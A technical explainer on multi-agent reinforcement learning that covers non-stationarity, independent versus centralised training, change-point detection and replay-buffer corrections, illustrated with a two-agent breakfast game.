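# Training several learning agents at once: the non-stationarity problem, centralised critics, fingerprints and counterfactual baselines

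## Several learners in one environment: the setting and the tools

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in the same environment. An agent can be a warehouse robot, a player in a video game or a program that runs one set of traffic lights. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase a numerical reward. The theory is mature for a single agent in a fixed environment, and some algorithms are proven to find the best policy. With a second learner, the environment is no longer fixed, because each agent is part of the other's environment and changes as it learns. This problem is called non-stationarity. Most methods in the field are single-agent methods modified to deal with it.

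### States, joint actions and rewards

The usual formal model is the Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as the "stochastic game". Both names are still used. In *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research*, Albrecht complains that papers often credit the model to Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), which applied it to learning agents.

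A Markov game has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function, and a reward function for each agent. At every time step all the agents act at once, and their actions form the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. Given the current state $s$ and the joint action, the transition function gives the probability $T(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ of each possible next state $s'$, and agent $i$'s reward function gives its reward $R_i(s, \mathbf{a})$. The game is called "Markov" because, once $s$ and $\mathbf{a}$ are given, earlier events affect neither these probabilities nor the rewards.

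A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 gives a reward $k$ steps away the weight $\gamma^k$, so later rewards count less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps from now counts as about 0.35. Littman suggests reading $\gamma$ as the probability that the game continues after the current move.

Albrecht points out that saying each agent maximises its own discounted reward is not enough to define the problem, because the reward one policy earns depends on the other agents' policies. Without knowing those, nobody can tell whether a policy has succeeded. A common solution is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent could gain by changing only its own.

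Teams of robots usually call for a more specific model than the general Markov game: the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, in which all agents receive the same reward and each sees only its own observation instead of the true state. In a typical case, from *MARL Warehouse Robots* (2025), each robot receives a local observation and picks one of five actions (turn left, turn right, go forward, load or unload, do nothing), and the team receives a shared reward for deliveries. Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss*, use a more detailed team reward. It rewards each robot's progress towards its goal and its arrival there, penalises collisions and every step a task stays unfinished, and averages the result over the fleet.

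A robot that saw a blocked aisle and then turned away needs to remember it. Policies in a Dec-POMDP therefore depend on the agent's history. Agent $i$ follows $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, where $h_i$ is the sequence of its own observations and actions so far in the episode. Many implementations simplify this by giving the policy only the latest observation. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warns that such policies can be arbitrarily worse than ones with memory, though they do well where the history contains little useful information.

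Dec-POMDPs are very hard to solve exactly. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein and colleagues proved that the finite-horizon problem with two or more agents is NEXP-complete, which rules out any algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The difficulty comes from the number of possible policies. If two robots each have five actions and two possible observations, then in a three-step episode each robot can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different observation histories. Each therefore has $5^7$ = 78,125 deterministic policies, and the pair has about 6.1 billion. With a fourth step, the pair has roughly $9 \times 10^{20}$. Learning methods do not search this space, but they give up guarantees as a result. Amato knows of no multi-agent algorithm that provably converges to the global optimum under partial observability.

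A smaller game makes the arithmetic easier. Two agents make a breakfast without conferring. Agent 1 picks pickles or cereal, agent 2 picks vodka or milk, and the episode ends. Both agents receive the same reward, which is 1 for pickles with vodka, 3 for cereal with milk and 0 for the other two combinations.

### Estimating what an action is worth

The return is the discounted sum of rewards from time step $t$ onwards, $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$. Reinforcement learning relies mainly on two averages of it. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agents follow the policies $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is how much better the action is than what the agent does on average. In a Dec-POMDP, histories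 take the place of states.

With several agents, agent $i$'s value is defined only when every agent's policy is specified, so Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, write it as conditional on the joint policy $\pi$. Suppose both breakfast agents choose by tossing a fair coin. The average reward is (1 + 0 + 0 + 3)/4, so $V$ = 1. For agent 1, cereal is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and pickles 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. The values 1.5 and 0.5 are agent 1's individual $Q$, which averages over agent 2's actions. The joint $Q$ has one entry for each joint action, and here its entries are the four payoffs. Biasing agent 2's coin would change agent 1's individual $Q$ but not the joint $Q$.

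In a longer game nobody hands the learner these averages, so it has to estimate them from experience. Q-learning keeps an estimate for every state and action and, after each step, moves one of them a little towards a target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Suppose a robot estimates the value of driving forward at 2. It drives forward and receives no reward, but reaches a spot where its best action has an estimated value of 4. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The gap of 1.6 is the temporal-difference error, and with a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1 the estimate rises to 2.16. Using the learner's own estimates, such as the 4 here, to build targets is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn at every step instead of waiting for the end of the episode. For one agent in a fixed, fully observed environment, the estimates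 converge to the true values, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable rate.

Large problems need a neural network in place of the table, and bootstrapping can then become unstable because every update to the network also shifts its targets. To stabilise training, the deep Q-network (DQN) adds a target network and a replay buffer. The target network is an older copy of the network that supplies the $Q(s',a')$ in the target and stays frozen between periodic updates. The replay buffer stores past steps, and the algorithm samples from it at random so that consecutive, nearly identical steps do not dominate an update. Under partial observability, the buffer has to hold sequences rather than single steps because the network needs the history.

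Q-learning can use replay because it is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy from data that another policy generated. Its target uses the best next action according to the current estimates, regardless of what the agent did next. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts it with Sarsa, an on-policy method whose target uses the next action that the current policy takes. Reusing old data assumes that the environment still responds as it did when the data went into the buffer, which may not be true when other agents are also learning.

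### Improving the policy directly

The alternative to deriving a policy from values is to give the policy adjustable parameters $\psi$ and push them in the direction that raises the expected return. The simplest such policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, plays an episode and then, for each action taken, changes the parameters by an amount proportional to

$$G\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The gradient term points in the direction that makes the action more likely, and the return $G$ scales it. The result equals the correct gradient on average, but individual samples vary widely, so a learner may need a great many episodes to estimate the gradient well.

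Subtracting a baseline $b(s)$ from the return reduces the variance of the gradient estimate. It affects only the variance (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025), leaving the expected gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the action. The baseline contributes $b(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$ to the expectation, which equals $b(s)\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)$. This is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1.

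The breakfast game shows how much this can help. Agent 1's policy has a single parameter, $\psi$, and chooses cereal with probability $1/(1+e^{-\psi})$. This probability is currently 0.5, so $\nabla \log \pi$ is +0.5 for cereal and −0.5 for pickles. Agent 2 still tosses its coin, so the four breakfasts are equally likely, and the natural baseline is the average reward of 1.

| Breakfast | Reward | Gradient sample, no baseline | Gradient sample, baseline of 1 |
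|---|---|---|---|
| Pickles, vodka | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Pickles, milk | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Cereal, vodka | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Cereal, milk | 3 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Mean | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance | 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.31 |

The mean push towards cereal is 0.25 with or without the baseline, but the baseline reduces the variance by almost half. Most of the remaining variance comes from agent 2's coin flip, and a constant baseline cannot remove it. The proof requires only that the baseline not depend on agent 1's own action, so it can depend on agent 2's action, as it does in COMA.

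Actor-critic methods join the two families. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a learned estimate of value, trained by bootstrapping. The actor's update replaces the full return with the critic's temporal-difference error,

$$\delta = r + \gamma \hat V(s') - \hat V(s)$$

which is a one-step sample of the advantage. If the critic is accurate, $\delta$ is positive when things go better than usual and negative when they go worse. The samples scatter less than whole-episode returns do, at the price of a bias whenever the critic is wrong. The basic versions are on-policy: they train on fresh episodes from the current policy and then throw the data away, so they have no replay buffer to go stale. Once training ends, only the actor has to choose actions, and the critic can go. Much of multi-agent learning rests on that small fact, since a component that never leaves the laboratory can have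 inputs that no robot will ever see.

### Three ways to organise the training

The most obvious approach is to treat the team as one agent. A central controller receives every observation and chooses the joint action, so any single-agent algorithm can be used. No other learners remain in the environment, and the controller can coordinate perfectly. But the number of joint actions is the number of actions per agent raised to the power of the number of agents. Two robots with five actions each have 25 joint actions, ten have 9,765,625, and twenty have about 95 trillion. A network with one output per joint action becomes impractical well before twenty robots.

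Albrecht cautions that adding agents increases the number of joint actions only when each new agent brings its own body and controls. A power plant with 1,000 control variables has the same number of joint settings whether one agent runs it or fifty do. In that case, splitting the variables among agents divides a huge problem into smaller ones.

A central controller can also avoid the explosion by picking actions one robot at a time, conditioning each choice on those already made. For ten robots, it then scores 50 options instead of nearly ten million. But every robot's action then depends on the choices and observations of others, so the fleet needs a central computer or reliable communication for as long as it operates. Sun and colleagues use a compromise in which a coordinator controls each group of robots centrally and the groups exchange messages that may fail to arrive. With twelve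 robots in groups of three, each coordinator would have 125 joint actions to consider, compared with 244 million for a single controller.

At the other extreme is independent learning, in which each agent runs its own single-agent algorithm on its own data and treats the others as part of the environment. The classic experiments are in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, 1993), where hunters on a grid, each with its own Q-learning table, pursued randomly moving prey. They did far better than hunters moving at random. In a version with two prey, where a capture took two hunters, each hunter learned to head straight for a prey. The hunters earned the reward if both happened to choose the same one and received a penalty otherwise, and their performance kept fluctuating as training continued. Tan attributed this to the hunters ignoring each other, since their input did not distinguish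 a nearby partner from a distant one. Hunters that could also see their partner's position learned more slowly at first, because they had more situations to explore, but later overtook the independent ones.

That result is evidence about missing information at least as much as about unstable learning, and it does not show that independent learners fail in general. They are simple, often perform well, and need little computation, an amount that does not grow sharply with the size of the team. They are also the only option when agents must learn while deployed and cannot pool their data. Their weakness is that each agent's estimates average over its partners' current behaviour, which shifts as the partners learn.

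In centralised training with decentralised execution, the algorithm may use any information during training, including all agents' observations, actions and policies, and even the true state of the environment. After training, each agent acts only on its own history. Amato calls this the most common arrangement in the field and remarks that nobody has formally defined it. In the actor-critic version, which includes MADDPG and COMA, each agent has its own actor, and a centralised critic that uses information from the whole team helps train the actors. Value factorisation instead learns a joint $Q$ as a combination of individual $Q$ functions, so that each agent can later choose its action using its own function. Sun and colleagues also train with a centralised critic, and their robots need no fleet-wide coordinator once deployed.

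The arrangement assumes that training and use are separate phases, so it does not apply where agents have to learn while in service, as Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) point out in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*. It also assumes that one program can collect every agent's data at every step, typically in a simulator or a fully instrumented laboratory. A company that trains its own warehouse fleet can meet both conditions fairly easily, but cars from rival manufacturers that learn on a public road cannot unless the manufacturers agree to share their logs. When the data come from a simulator, its errors affect every agent's training data at once, so a team can learn to coordinate flawlessly around a floor plan or a motor delay that the real building does not have.

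## Why each learner's target moves, and how to detect it

An independent learner's data contain its own actions, its rewards and the states it visits, but not what the other agents did. The environment it faces is therefore an average over their choices. Write $\pi_{-i}(\mathbf{a}_{-i} \mid s)$ for the probability that the agents other than $i$ choose the actions $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ in state $s$. Agent $i$ then faces these transition probabilities and expected rewards:

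$$\bar T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(\mathbf{a}_{-i} \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i})$$

$$\bar R_i(s, a_i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(\mathbf{a}_{-i} \mid s)\; R_i(s, a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i})$$

While the other agents' policies stay fixed, the averages $\bar T_i$ and $\bar R_i$ do too, and agent $i$ has an ordinary single-agent problem. Single-agent algorithms are then enough, as Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) note in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*. Once the others learn, $\pi_{-i}$ changes, so $\bar T_i$ and $\bar R_i$ change as well, although the game's own $T$ and $R_i$ do not. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019) describe the problem in the same terms in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

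Suppose two robots share a junction, and robot 1 gets across whenever robot 2 stays out. If robot 2 enters 20% of the time, driving forward works for robot 1 with probability 0.8. If training then leads robot 2 to enter 70% of the time, the same action in the same state works with probability 0.3, even though the junction itself hasn't changed.

Q-learning's convergence proof assumes fixed transition probabilities and reward distributions, and partners that are also learning break that assumption. The proof also needs a suitably shrinking learning rate, which Maisonhaute and colleagues define by two conditions: $\sum_t \alpha_t = \infty$ (the steps are large enough in total to overcome a bad start) and $\sum_t \alpha_t^2 < \infty$ (they shrink fast enough for the estimate to settle). A learner can meet both of these conditions whatever its partners do.

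### The breakfast game with a changing partner

The breakfast game is the "Morning Game" of *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also used it as a test case. If agent 2 picks milk with probability $q$, cereal is worth $3q$ to agent 1 and pickles are worth $1 - q$. These are equal when $q = 1/4$, so agent 1's best choice switches from pickles to cereal as $q$ rises past $1/4$.

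| Probability of milk, $q$ | Value of cereal | Value of pickles | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Pickles |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Equal |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Cereal |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.1 | Cereal |

Agent 2's target moves in the same way. If agent 1 picks cereal with probability $p$, milk is worth $3p$ and vodka is worth $1 - p$. As agent 1 shifts towards cereal, milk gains value, agent 2 picks it more often, and cereal gains value too. The agents' interests coincide here and their choices can settle, but in a game of opposed interests, such as rock-paper-scissors, they may keep changing their strategies in response to each other for ever.

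The shrinking learning rate that the convergence proof requires now makes each agent slow to adjust when the other changes its policy. The rate $\alpha_t = 1/t$ meets both conditions and makes each estimate the plain average of every sample so far. Suppose agent 1 samples cereal 1,000 times while $q$ is 0.1, and agent 2 then changes $q$ to 0.5. Agent 1's estimate starts near 0.3 and needs another 11,000 samples of cereal to reach 1.4, still short of the true 1.5. With a constant rate of 0.1, it reaches 1.4 in 24 samples.

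A constant rate keeps the estimate noisy. Cereal's reward is 0 or 3, so when $q$ is near 0.5, an estimate with $\alpha = 0.1$ fluctuates around the true value with a standard deviation of about 0.34. With $\alpha = 0.01$ the standard deviation is 0.11, but the estimate lags further behind. If $q$ rises by 0.001 per sample, cereal's value rises by 0.003, and the estimate trails it by roughly $0.003/\alpha$, which is 0.03 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.3 for $\alpha = 0.01$. A rate of 0.03 is a better compromise here, with a lag of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.19.

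A learner can track its partners if they change little over the roughly $1/\alpha$ samples that dominate its estimate. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues similarly define "slow adaptation" as a small upper limit on how far an opponent's policy can move between rounds. But only samples of the action being estimated count. An agent that has settled on pickles and chooses at random in 10% of episodes tries cereal in only 5% of them, so it takes about 480 episodes to collect its 24 samples of cereal, the action whose estimate it most needs to revise.

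### Problems that look similar

A reward of 0 for cereal could have several causes. Agent 2 may have learned to prefer vodka, or it may still prefer milk and have picked vodka once to explore. In a noisier game, the reward itself could be random. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, treat these as separate problems and point out that an agent that cannot observe its team-mates' actions does not know which one it faces.

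Exploration at a constant rate adds noise without moving the target. If agent 2 prefers milk but always chooses at random in 10% of episodes, $q$ stays at 0.95 and cereal stays worth 2.85. The noise grows with the number of agents. When $n$ agents each explore 10% of the time, the chance that at least one is exploring is $1 - 0.9^n$, or 19% for two agents and 65% for ten. The target does move when other agents adapt to exploratory actions as if they were a new policy, because this changes their own policies.

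Partial observability is a different problem. A robot that cannot see whether a door is open will get different results from the same action even with every other robot switched off. Credit assignment would also be a problem with fixed policies. After cereal with vodka, both agents receive 0, and neither can tell from the reward which of them should have chosen differently. The environment itself may also change. If the shop starts selling sour milk, the payoffs change, and even a central controller with no other learners around it has to relearn them.

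### How often independent learning fails

Independent Q-learning often works even though it violates a condition of Q-learning's convergence proof. Matignon and colleagues ran it on a range of cooperative games and counted how often the agents ended up on the best joint action.

| Game | Runs that found the best joint action |
|---|---|
| Penalty game, two agents, no penalty | 100% |
| Penalty game, two agents, penalty of 100 | 97% |
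| Climbing game, two agents | 16% |
| Larger penalty game, four agents, fixed rewards | 100% |
| Larger penalty game, four agents, random rewards | 6% |

In the two-agent penalty game, the agents earn 10 if both choose action *a* or both choose *c*, and receive a penalty if one chooses *a* and the other *c*. In the climbing game, the agents earn 11, the best outcome, if both choose *a*, but lose 30 if one chooses *a* and the other *b*. Against a partner that chooses at random, *a* earns −6.33 on average and the safe action *c* earns 1.67, so each agent learns to avoid *a* even though both choosing it is the best outcome, which is called a shadowed equilibrium.

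The partners were learning in every one of these games, so non-stationarity alone does not explain why some runs succeeded and others failed. The payoffs also matter a great deal. The random version adds noise, but it also raises the average reward of a second-best outcome from 2 to 9, close to the optimum of 10. Some of the drop from 100% to 6% with four agents may therefore reflect a harder choice rather than noise.

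The exploration schedule also affects the success rate. Matignon and colleagues made the agents' choices less random over time by multiplying a "temperature" by a fixed factor after each repetition of the game. In the penalty game with the penalty of 100, factors of 0.9, 0.99, 0.995, 0.997 and 0.998 gave success rates of 0%, 62%, 84%, 97% and 73%. As exploration fades, each agent's partner becomes more predictable, but if exploration fades too soon, the agents settle before finding the best outcome. The 97% in the table comes from a tuned schedule, and someone applying the method to a new task would have to find a good schedule by trial and error.

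Independent learners can also make some progress in large teams. In a simulation of 270 small actuators pushing an object across a surface, independent Q-learners needed about 20 steps to reach the goal after 300 trials, compared with an optimum of about three, and their policies remained unstable. At most 16 actuators can affect the object at once, so the coordination problem is much smaller than if all 270 had to coordinate.

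Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort responses to non-stationarity by what an algorithm assumes about the other agents. Plain Q-learning *ignores* their changes. Algorithms that *forget* give recent experience more weight, as a constant learning rate does. Others *respond to a target opponent*, as Littman's Minimax-Q does by preparing for an opponent that tries to minimise the agent's reward. Some *learn a model* of the opponent's current strategy and update it when the opponent switches. The most complex, *theory of mind* algorithms, assume that the opponent is modelling them and reason about its reasoning. The categories are ordered by complexity, but the more complex methods do not necessarily perform better. Papoudakis and colleagues, who concentrate on deep learning, instead group methods by technique: centralised critics, decentralised training, opponent models, communication between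 agents, and meta-learning, which looks for starting parameters that adapt quickly.

### Detecting it in a training run

The most direct test is to freeze the partners. Training continues twice from the same checkpoint of the whole team, once with every agent learning and once with only agent 1 learning. The second run also keeps the partners' exploration rates fixed. Agent 1 starts both runs with an empty replay buffer, so that old data do not delay its recovery. If agent 1 improves only when its partners are frozen, their learning was the obstacle. If it does no better with frozen partners, the cause is more likely to be partial observability, noise or the learning algorithm itself. The test needs several random seeds, because agent 1 can recover by luck in a single run.

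Passing this test does not mean the team performs well. If agent 2 is frozen at $q = 0.1$, agent 1 will learn to pick pickles and earn 0.9, when the pair could earn 3. Partners with memory also complicate the result, because even when frozen they act on histories that agent 1 may not see.

If the algorithm uses a replay buffer, a check that takes less work is to compare the value error on old and new samples, which should differ if the old experience is stale. Suppose half of agent 1's cereal samples date from $q = 0.1$ and half from $q = 0.5$. An estimate trained on both settles at 0.9. The average error (reward minus estimate) is then −0.6 on the old samples and +0.6 on the new ones, a clear sign that the agent's target has moved.

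This comparison needs the signed error, but training software usually logs the squared error, which in this example averages 1.17 on the old samples and 2.61 on the new ones. The new samples look worse mainly because a partner at $q = 0.5$ is less predictable than one at $q = 0.1$, so an engineer reading the log could easily mistake the stale data for the good data. The comparison should also be between samples with the same situation and action, because an agent's older policy will have visited different states. An error that varies with the age of the samples shows only that something changed, which could be the environment rather than the partner.

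### Automatic alarms

Change-point detection looks for when the process behind a stream of data changes. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a detector called Patterns of Past Rewards (PPR) that needs only each episode's return. PPR averages the last eight returns and keeps a running measure of how sharply that average is changing. It then uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the ten latest values of this measure with a sample of earlier ones. The test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and PPR raises an alarm if that gap is large enough.

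They tested it on two agents trained with MADDPG. A "speaker" sees the colour of the goal and sends a message, and a "listener" has to move to the landmark of that colour. Training lasted 40,000 episodes. At episode 20,000 they either gave the landmarks new colours or changed the reward so that a different landmark became the target. The table gives averages over three runs of each scenario.

| Detector | Delay after new target (episodes) | Delay after new colours (episodes) | Alarms before the shift (target, colours) |
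|---|---|---|---|
| Full PPR | 251 | 262 | 10.7, 8.3 |
| Test on smoothed returns only | 104 | 52 | 298, 300 |
| Test on raw returns | 18,424 (one run in three) | 4,178 (one run in three) | 0, 0.3 |

The test on smoothed returns had the shortest delays, 104 and 52 episodes, but these are hardly evidence of detection because it was raising an alarm about every 67 episodes before anything had changed. Random alarms at that rate would follow any event after about 67 episodes. PPR did detect the changes sooner than random alarms at its own rate would have, since its early alarms came roughly 1,900 and 2,400 episodes apart. However, this advantage is sensitive to the number of returns averaged. In the colour scenario, averaging over five returns instead of eight raised the delay to 674 episodes, and averaging over ten raised it to 1,100. An operator would also struggle to tell from the alarms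 when the target had changed, because PPR raised about 11 before the change and about 12 in the equally long period after it.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about learning partners, because both shifts were changes to the task. Partners usually change gradually, and PPR's second step is designed to give gradual changes little weight. A partner's behaviour can also change without affecting returns. If agent 1 picks cereal with probability 1/4, the pair's average reward is 0.75 whatever agent 2 does, even if agent 2 switches from always choosing vodka to always choosing milk.

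### How far a partner's update can move a value

Anyone who controls the training can measure policy changes directly instead of inferring them from rewards. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems*, offer a formula that connects such changes to their effect on other agents. Suppose a group of agents switches from old policies $\tilde\pi^k$ to new ones $\hat\pi^k$. According to their theorem, the total expected return of the agents outside the group rises by at most

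$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; r_{\max} \sum_k D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}(\hat\pi^k \,\|\, \tilde\pi^k)$$

$r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value of the outside agents' combined reward in one step. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the maximum is over observations. The theorem assumes the agents outside the group keep their policies fixed and every agent acts independently on its current observation. It therefore covers one group's update at a time and does not show whether agents that all learn at once will converge.

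As printed, the bound is also wrong for small changes. Let agent 1 always choose cereal, let $q$ go from 0.5 to 0.6, and set $\gamma$ to 0. Agent 1's value rises by 0.3, from 1.5 to 1.8. The divergence is about 0.020, so the formula allows a change of at most 0.085. The error is in a step of the proof that replaces another measure of distance with the divergence. Pinsker's inequality, the standard result for that step, uses the square root of the divergence. With the sum under a square root, the limit becomes 0.60 and the example satisfies it. The correction matters in practice because cutting the divergence to a quarter then only halves the limit. Duan and colleagues use the quantities in their bound as feedback to a language model that writes example behaviour for the agents, so the mistake does not by itself invalidate their experimental results.

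Even the corrected bound is too loose for long tasks. If the agents repeat the breakfast game indefinitely with $\gamma = 0.99$, the same shift in $q$ gives a bound of about 6,000, although no policies could earn a return above 300. A more informative test is to play the old and new versions of agent 2 against the same frozen agent 1 and compare the returns.

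## Reusing old experience: importance weights and fingerprints

A replay buffer makes the moving-target problem worse. Even without a buffer, an independent learner lags behind its partners by an amount that depends on its learning rate. Replay also makes it keep relearning how its partners used to behave, because each random batch mixes outcomes from many past versions of them.

Suppose agent 2's probability of choosing milk, $q$, has risen steadily from 0.1 to 0.3 over 2,000 breakfast games, and agent 1 has tried each food at a constant rate throughout. Agent 1's buffer reflects an average $q$ of 0.2. From this data, agent 1 estimates that cereal is worth 0.6 and pickles 0.8, so it prefers pickles. But at the current $q$ of 0.3, cereal is worth 0.9 and pickles 0.7. Agent 1's mistaken preference for pickles also makes milk less rewarding for agent 2.

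*When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out that random sampling from a buffer big enough to keep everything replays old steps more often than new ones, because the old steps have been available for longer. If a learner adds one episode at a time and draws ten at random after each, over 2,500 episodes it replays the first about 84 times and the 1,250th about seven times.

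### Short buffers and no buffers

*Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) reports that researchers at the time commonly worked around the problem by keeping only a short, recent buffer or by turning replay off.

A short buffer holds less outdated data but gives noisier estimates. If agent 1 keeps only its last 500 episodes, the average $q$ in the buffer is 0.275, and cereal (0.83) correctly ranks above pickles (0.73). But if agent 1 mostly picks pickles and tries cereal in 5% of episodes, the buffer contains only 25 samples of cereal. The standard error of cereal's estimated value is then about 0.27, well above the gap of 0.10 that agent 1 needs to detect. The full buffer has 100 samples and a standard error of 0.12, but its estimate is centred on the wrong value.

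Turning replay off removes stale data, but it also makes the training data less varied. In the StarCraft experiments of Foerster and colleagues, teams without replay did worse in every setting than teams with uncorrected replay. Once exploration had faded, the learners without replay trained almost entirely on their own preferred behaviour. An occasional exploratory action then took them into situations whose values they had not updated for many iterations, and they used those outdated values as targets.

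How much a learner loses by giving up replay depends on how easily it can get fresh data. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) introduced PQN, a version of deep Q-learning (DQN) that replaces the replay buffer with many copies of the environment running in parallel, so each batch is both recent and varied. PQN was competitive with QMIX, a value-factorisation method, on Smax, a benchmark modelled on StarCraft combat, and it ran up to 50 times faster than traditional DQN. A team with a fast simulator may therefore not need replay, but a team that collects its data on six real robots still needs it.

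The old workaround is still in use. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), independent deep Q-learners play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours and discard their stored steps after every update. Each game is short and takes little compute to repeat, so losing the data matters less.

### Replaying the same moments

Two agents with separate buffers can also draw batches from different periods. *Deep Decentralized Multi-task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Omidshafiei, Pazis and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this problem with a game in which two agents succeed if both choose action 1 or both choose action 2. If one agent's batch comes mostly from episodes where action 1 worked and the other's from episodes where action 2 worked, they learn to choose different actions and fail.

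Their solution, concurrent experience replay, makes every agent sample the same episodes and the same time steps. The agents store their own observations and actions under shared episode and step numbers, and agree on a random seed before training. Their random number generators then pick identical samples, so the agents need no communication even while learning. Because the agents have recurrent networks, each sample is a short sequence of steps. A sequence may start before the episode begins or run past its end, with the missing steps discarded, so that every step has an equal chance of selection. Omidshafiei and colleagues found this equal chance especially important for learning speed in tasks that give a reward only at the end.

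Concurrent replay keeps the agents' updates consistent with each other, but the replayed episodes can still be out of date. If both breakfast agents replay a morning of pickles and vodka, they both move back towards that outcome. The method's contribution to the results is also unclear. In the main experiments, agents on a grid had to capture moving targets simultaneously. These experiments compared learners with and without hysteretic learning (a smaller learning rate for disappointing results), but did not isolate the effect of synchronised sampling.

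### Weighting each sample by the partners' current behaviour

Foerster and colleagues proposed two ways of keeping the buffer. The first corrects for changes in each agent's environment using importance sampling, a standard statistical method for estimating an average under one distribution from data drawn under another. This is possible because whoever runs centralised training knows every agent's policy at every stage, and so knows exactly how each agent's environment has changed.

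When agent $i$ stores a step, the program also records the probability that the other agents' policies gave to the actions they took. When it replays the step, it computes the probability of the same actions under their current policies. The ratio of the two is the importance weight, which multiplies the squared error in the usual DQN loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{j=1}^{b} \frac{\pi_{-i}^{\text{now}}(\mathbf{a}_{-i}^{j} \mid s^{j})}{\pi_{-i}^{\text{then}}(\mathbf{a}_{-i}^{j} \mid s^{j})}\,\big[\,y^{j} - Q_i(s^{j}, a_i^{j}; \theta)\,\big]^2$$

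Here $b$ is the number of samples in the batch, $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $y^j$ is the usual Q-learning target. The weight corrects only for changes in the other agents' policies. It leaves out agent $i$'s own old policy because Q-learning is off-policy.

In the breakfast game, suppose agent 1 has 100 samples of cereal from when $q$ was 0.1 and replays them when $q$ is 0.5. Ten of them ended with milk and a reward of 3, and ninety with vodka and a reward of 0. Milk's weight is 0.5/0.1 = 5 and vodka's is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The ten milk samples therefore count as 50, and so do the ninety vodka samples, which matches a partner that now picks each drink half the time. The weighted average reward is 1.5, cereal's true current value, while the unweighted average is 0.3.

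The correction reduces precision because ten of the 100 samples now carry half the total weight. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, is the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative, which here is 36. When several partners act independently, the joint weight is the product of their individual weights, and the effective fractions also multiply. If four partners have all changed in this way, the fraction is $0.36^4$, or 1.7%, so a buffer of 10,000 samples is only as informative as about 170 equally weighted ones.

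The method also works only if the old policies gave every relevant action a nonzero probability. If agent 2 never chose milk in the past, the buffer contains no breakfasts of cereal and milk, and reweighting the existing data can't make up for that.

### What clipping does to the correction

To limit the variance, Foerster and colleagues clipped the weights to the range from 0.01 to 2. With a limit of 2, the ten milk samples count as 20 and the ninety vodka samples still count as 50. The value that minimises the loss for cereal is then (20 × 3)/70 = 0.86, well below the unclipped estimate of 1.5. The matching estimate for pickles is 50/70 = 0.71, so agent 1 still makes the right choice, but narrowly. With a limit of 1.5, the estimates would be 0.69 for cereal and 0.77 for pickles, and agent 1 would wrongly choose pickles.

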